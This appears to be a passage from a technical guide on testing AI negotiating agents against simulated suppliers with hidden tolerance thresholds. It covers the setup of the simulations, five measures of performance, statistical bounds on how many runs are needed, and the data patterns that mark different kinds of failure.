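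*TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a negotiation test that can also be used to explain why an agent did poorly. Thirteen models each negotiated a price in the same 1,800 episodes. The simulated counterpart had a hidden limit, a hidden level of urgency and a conciliatory, neutral or aggressive stance. Some counterparts gave honest clues in their messages, others gave muted or noisy ones, and some were deliberately hostile. In some episodes no price could suit both sides, so the right decision was to leave. The strongest models nearly always reached a deal when one was possible, but differed in how much they gained and how well they judged the other side.

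Because the researchers wrote the counterpart's rules, they could calculate what a well-informed agent should believe after every message. They compared a model that made its own inferences with one that received the correct probabilities and one that knew the hidden values, which let them distinguish errors in the model's estimates from errors in its decisions.

These tests examine whether an agent can infer the other party's limit, but each negotiation ends when the parties agree or give up. An agent therefore can't ask the same supplier for a bit more every month, and it has no future relationship to lose.

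### Setting up a test

The following procedure combines these ideas for an agent in a long relationship.

1. Build simulated counterparties and draw each one's threshold from a known distribution. The agent may know the distribution but not the draw. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) uses a similar arrangement, in which some bargainers know only that the other side's limit is equally likely to be anywhere between two prices.
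2. Include fixed, noisy, drifting and responsive thresholds. Let some counterparties warn before they leave and others leave at once.
3. Test each type in an ordinary year, in a year that ends with a final deadline, and in a year with a deadline when the agent is also far behind its savings target. Keep everything else the same.
4. Keep some types of counterparty out of training altogether. If the agent trained on suppliers whose limits were spread evenly, test it on suppliers that follow a precedent or count the year's total.
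5. Repeat some runs with the correct F supplied to the agent, and others with θ itself.
6. Use one fixed version of the model, and record what the agent chose as well as what happened.

For the supplier, the four kinds of threshold might look like this:

| Threshold | Rule in the simulator |
|---|---|
| Fixed | One value between 0.3 and 1, drawn at the start |
| Noisy | A stable level, plus or minus up to 0.05 each month |
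| Drifting | Falls by 0.005 a month whatever the agent does |
| Responsive | Falls by twice the increase in the agent's demand over the past year |

The third step avoids the problem with Payne's deadlines by keeping the supplier and the history the same. If the agent's behavior changes, the designer can attribute the change to the deadline or to the losing position.

### What to measure

No single number is enough, because an agent can avoid every crossing by asking for nothing. The designer needs five measures:

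| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Crossing rate | Share of complete runs with at least one crossing |
| Margin | The agent's own estimate of θ minus its demand, and the true θ minus its demand, both at the closest point |
| Trend | Average change in demand per month, and the largest change in any one month |
| Goal achieved | Savings as a share of what the best policy would earn under the same cap on risk |
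| Response to warnings | Demand after a warning minus demand in an identical run without the warning |

An agent's intended margin can differ a lot from its actual margin. An agent that believes θ is 0.5 and asks for 0.4 intends a margin of 0.1. If θ is really 0.41, the actual margin is 0.01, and the agent nearly lost the supplier. A large intended margin with a small actual one suggests that the agent estimated θ badly.

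For the last measure, the simulated suppliers should follow through on their warnings at a known rate. Otherwise the designer can't tell whether an agent that ignores a warning is reckless or has correctly recognised a bluff.

Averages over a whole run can mislead. Suppose three agents each deal for a year with a supplier that has already accepted a demand of 0.30, and every θ from 0.3 to 1 is equally likely. The table shows what each agent would demand if the supplier never left.

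| Agent | Month 1 | Month 6 | Month 11 | Month 12 | Average | Chance of a crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.300 | 0% |
| Rises by 0.01 a month | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.355 | 16% |
| Jumps at the deadline | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.325 | 43% |

The agent that jumps demands less on average than the one that rises steadily, but it is almost three times as likely to lose the supplier. A test that stopped after 11 months could not have distinguished the agent that jumps from the steady agent, so each run has to last as long as the real contract.

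### How many runs are enough

Suppose the agent completes 300 independent runs without a crossing. This does not show that it never crosses. If its true crossing rate is p, the chance of 300 clean runs in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01.

If an agent never crosses the counterparty's tolerance threshold in 300 runs, the test rules out crossing rates above about 1% with 95% confidence. Lowering that bound to 0.1% requires about 3,000 runs without a crossing. A single crossing in 300 runs raises the bound to about 1.6%.

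The bound applies to a whole run. If each run lasts a year, a 1% rate still allows a 9.6% chance of losing the supplier over ten years.

The runs also have to be independent. If the designer creates only 30 simulated suppliers and uses each one ten times, the repeats may add almost no information. In the worst case, the 300 runs count as only 30, and the bound rises to 9.5%. Dividing the runs between conditions also weakens the bound for each one. Four kinds of threshold in three situations make 12 combinations, so 300 runs allow 25 for each, and 25 runs without a crossing only rule out rates above about 11%. An agent that crossed the threshold in 10% of runs in one combination and never elsewhere would have a 7% chance of passing the whole test. To get the 1% bound for each combination, the designer needs 3,600 runs.

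Requiring no crossings is also stricter than it looks. An agent with a true crossing rate of 1% would fail 95% of the time. To have a 90% chance of passing, it would need a true rate of about 0.035%. A designer who accepts a 1% crossing rate should therefore plan for more runs and allow a few crossings.

A quicker method works when the threshold is fixed and the supplier gives no warnings. The simulated supplier accepts everything for a year, and the designer records the agent's highest demand, x. A real supplier with a fixed threshold would have given the same replies until the agent crossed it, so F(x) is the chance of a crossing in that run. One run that reaches 0.41 is enough to find the 16% risk in the table above, while counting crossings would take dozens of runs to give a rough estimate. If the agent's choices are partly random, the designer can average F(x) over several runs. The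 method fails if the supplier's replies hint at its limit, because the agent would then have behaved differently with different suppliers.

More runs don't help if the simulated suppliers are unrealistic. League and Dawson point out that running one model a thousand times can give a very precise but wrong answer, and the same is true of one simulator. The 1% bound applies only to suppliers drawn from the designer's distribution. The designer can check the simulator by replaying cases from the purchasing records and seeing whether the simulated supplier responds as the real one did.

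### What each failure looks like

Different failures can produce the same crossing rate, but they leave different patterns in the other measures.

| Failure | Pattern in the data |
|---|---|
| Too timid | No crossings, low savings, and almost the same demand for tolerant and intolerant suppliers |
| Bad estimate of the limit | Crossings at demands the agent considered safe, which become rare when it receives the correct F |
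| Disregard for the limit | Crossings that continue even when the agent knows θ |
| Ratcheting | Demand rises after each acceptance, and crossings become more common late in the run |
| Deadline effect | Demand stays level and then jumps, but not in the matching run without a deadline |
| No response to warnings | Demand after a warning is the same as in the matching run without one |
| Using warnings to find the limit | Demand drops after a warning and returns to just below the old level when the waiting period ends |
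| Memorised counterparties | Few crossings with familiar types of supplier and many with new ones |
| Shifting the burden | Discounts stay level while late payments and rush orders increase |

Some of these patterns can be harmless. If crossing the threshold brings only a mild complaint, the best policy tries a few higher demands early and then stops. Rising demands in the first months are a failure only if the best policy for that kind of supplier would not have raised them. The designer should therefore calculate the benchmark separately for each type of threshold.

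The pattern also suggests what to fix. An agent that stops crossing the threshold when it receives the correct F needs better evidence about its suppliers, and stricter training would probably make it too cautious. An agent that crosses even when it knows θ has a flawed objective, so more records won't help. If the agent jumps at the deadline, the designer can add a loss for ending the contract on bad terms or extend the cap to the final month.

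After each fix, the designer should test the agent on new counterparties. Suppose every version of an agent crosses the threshold in 1% of runs. Each version then has only a 5% chance of completing 300 runs without a crossing, but if the designer tries 20 versions, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. That version is no safer than the others, and a second set of 300 runs would show at least one crossing 95% of the time.
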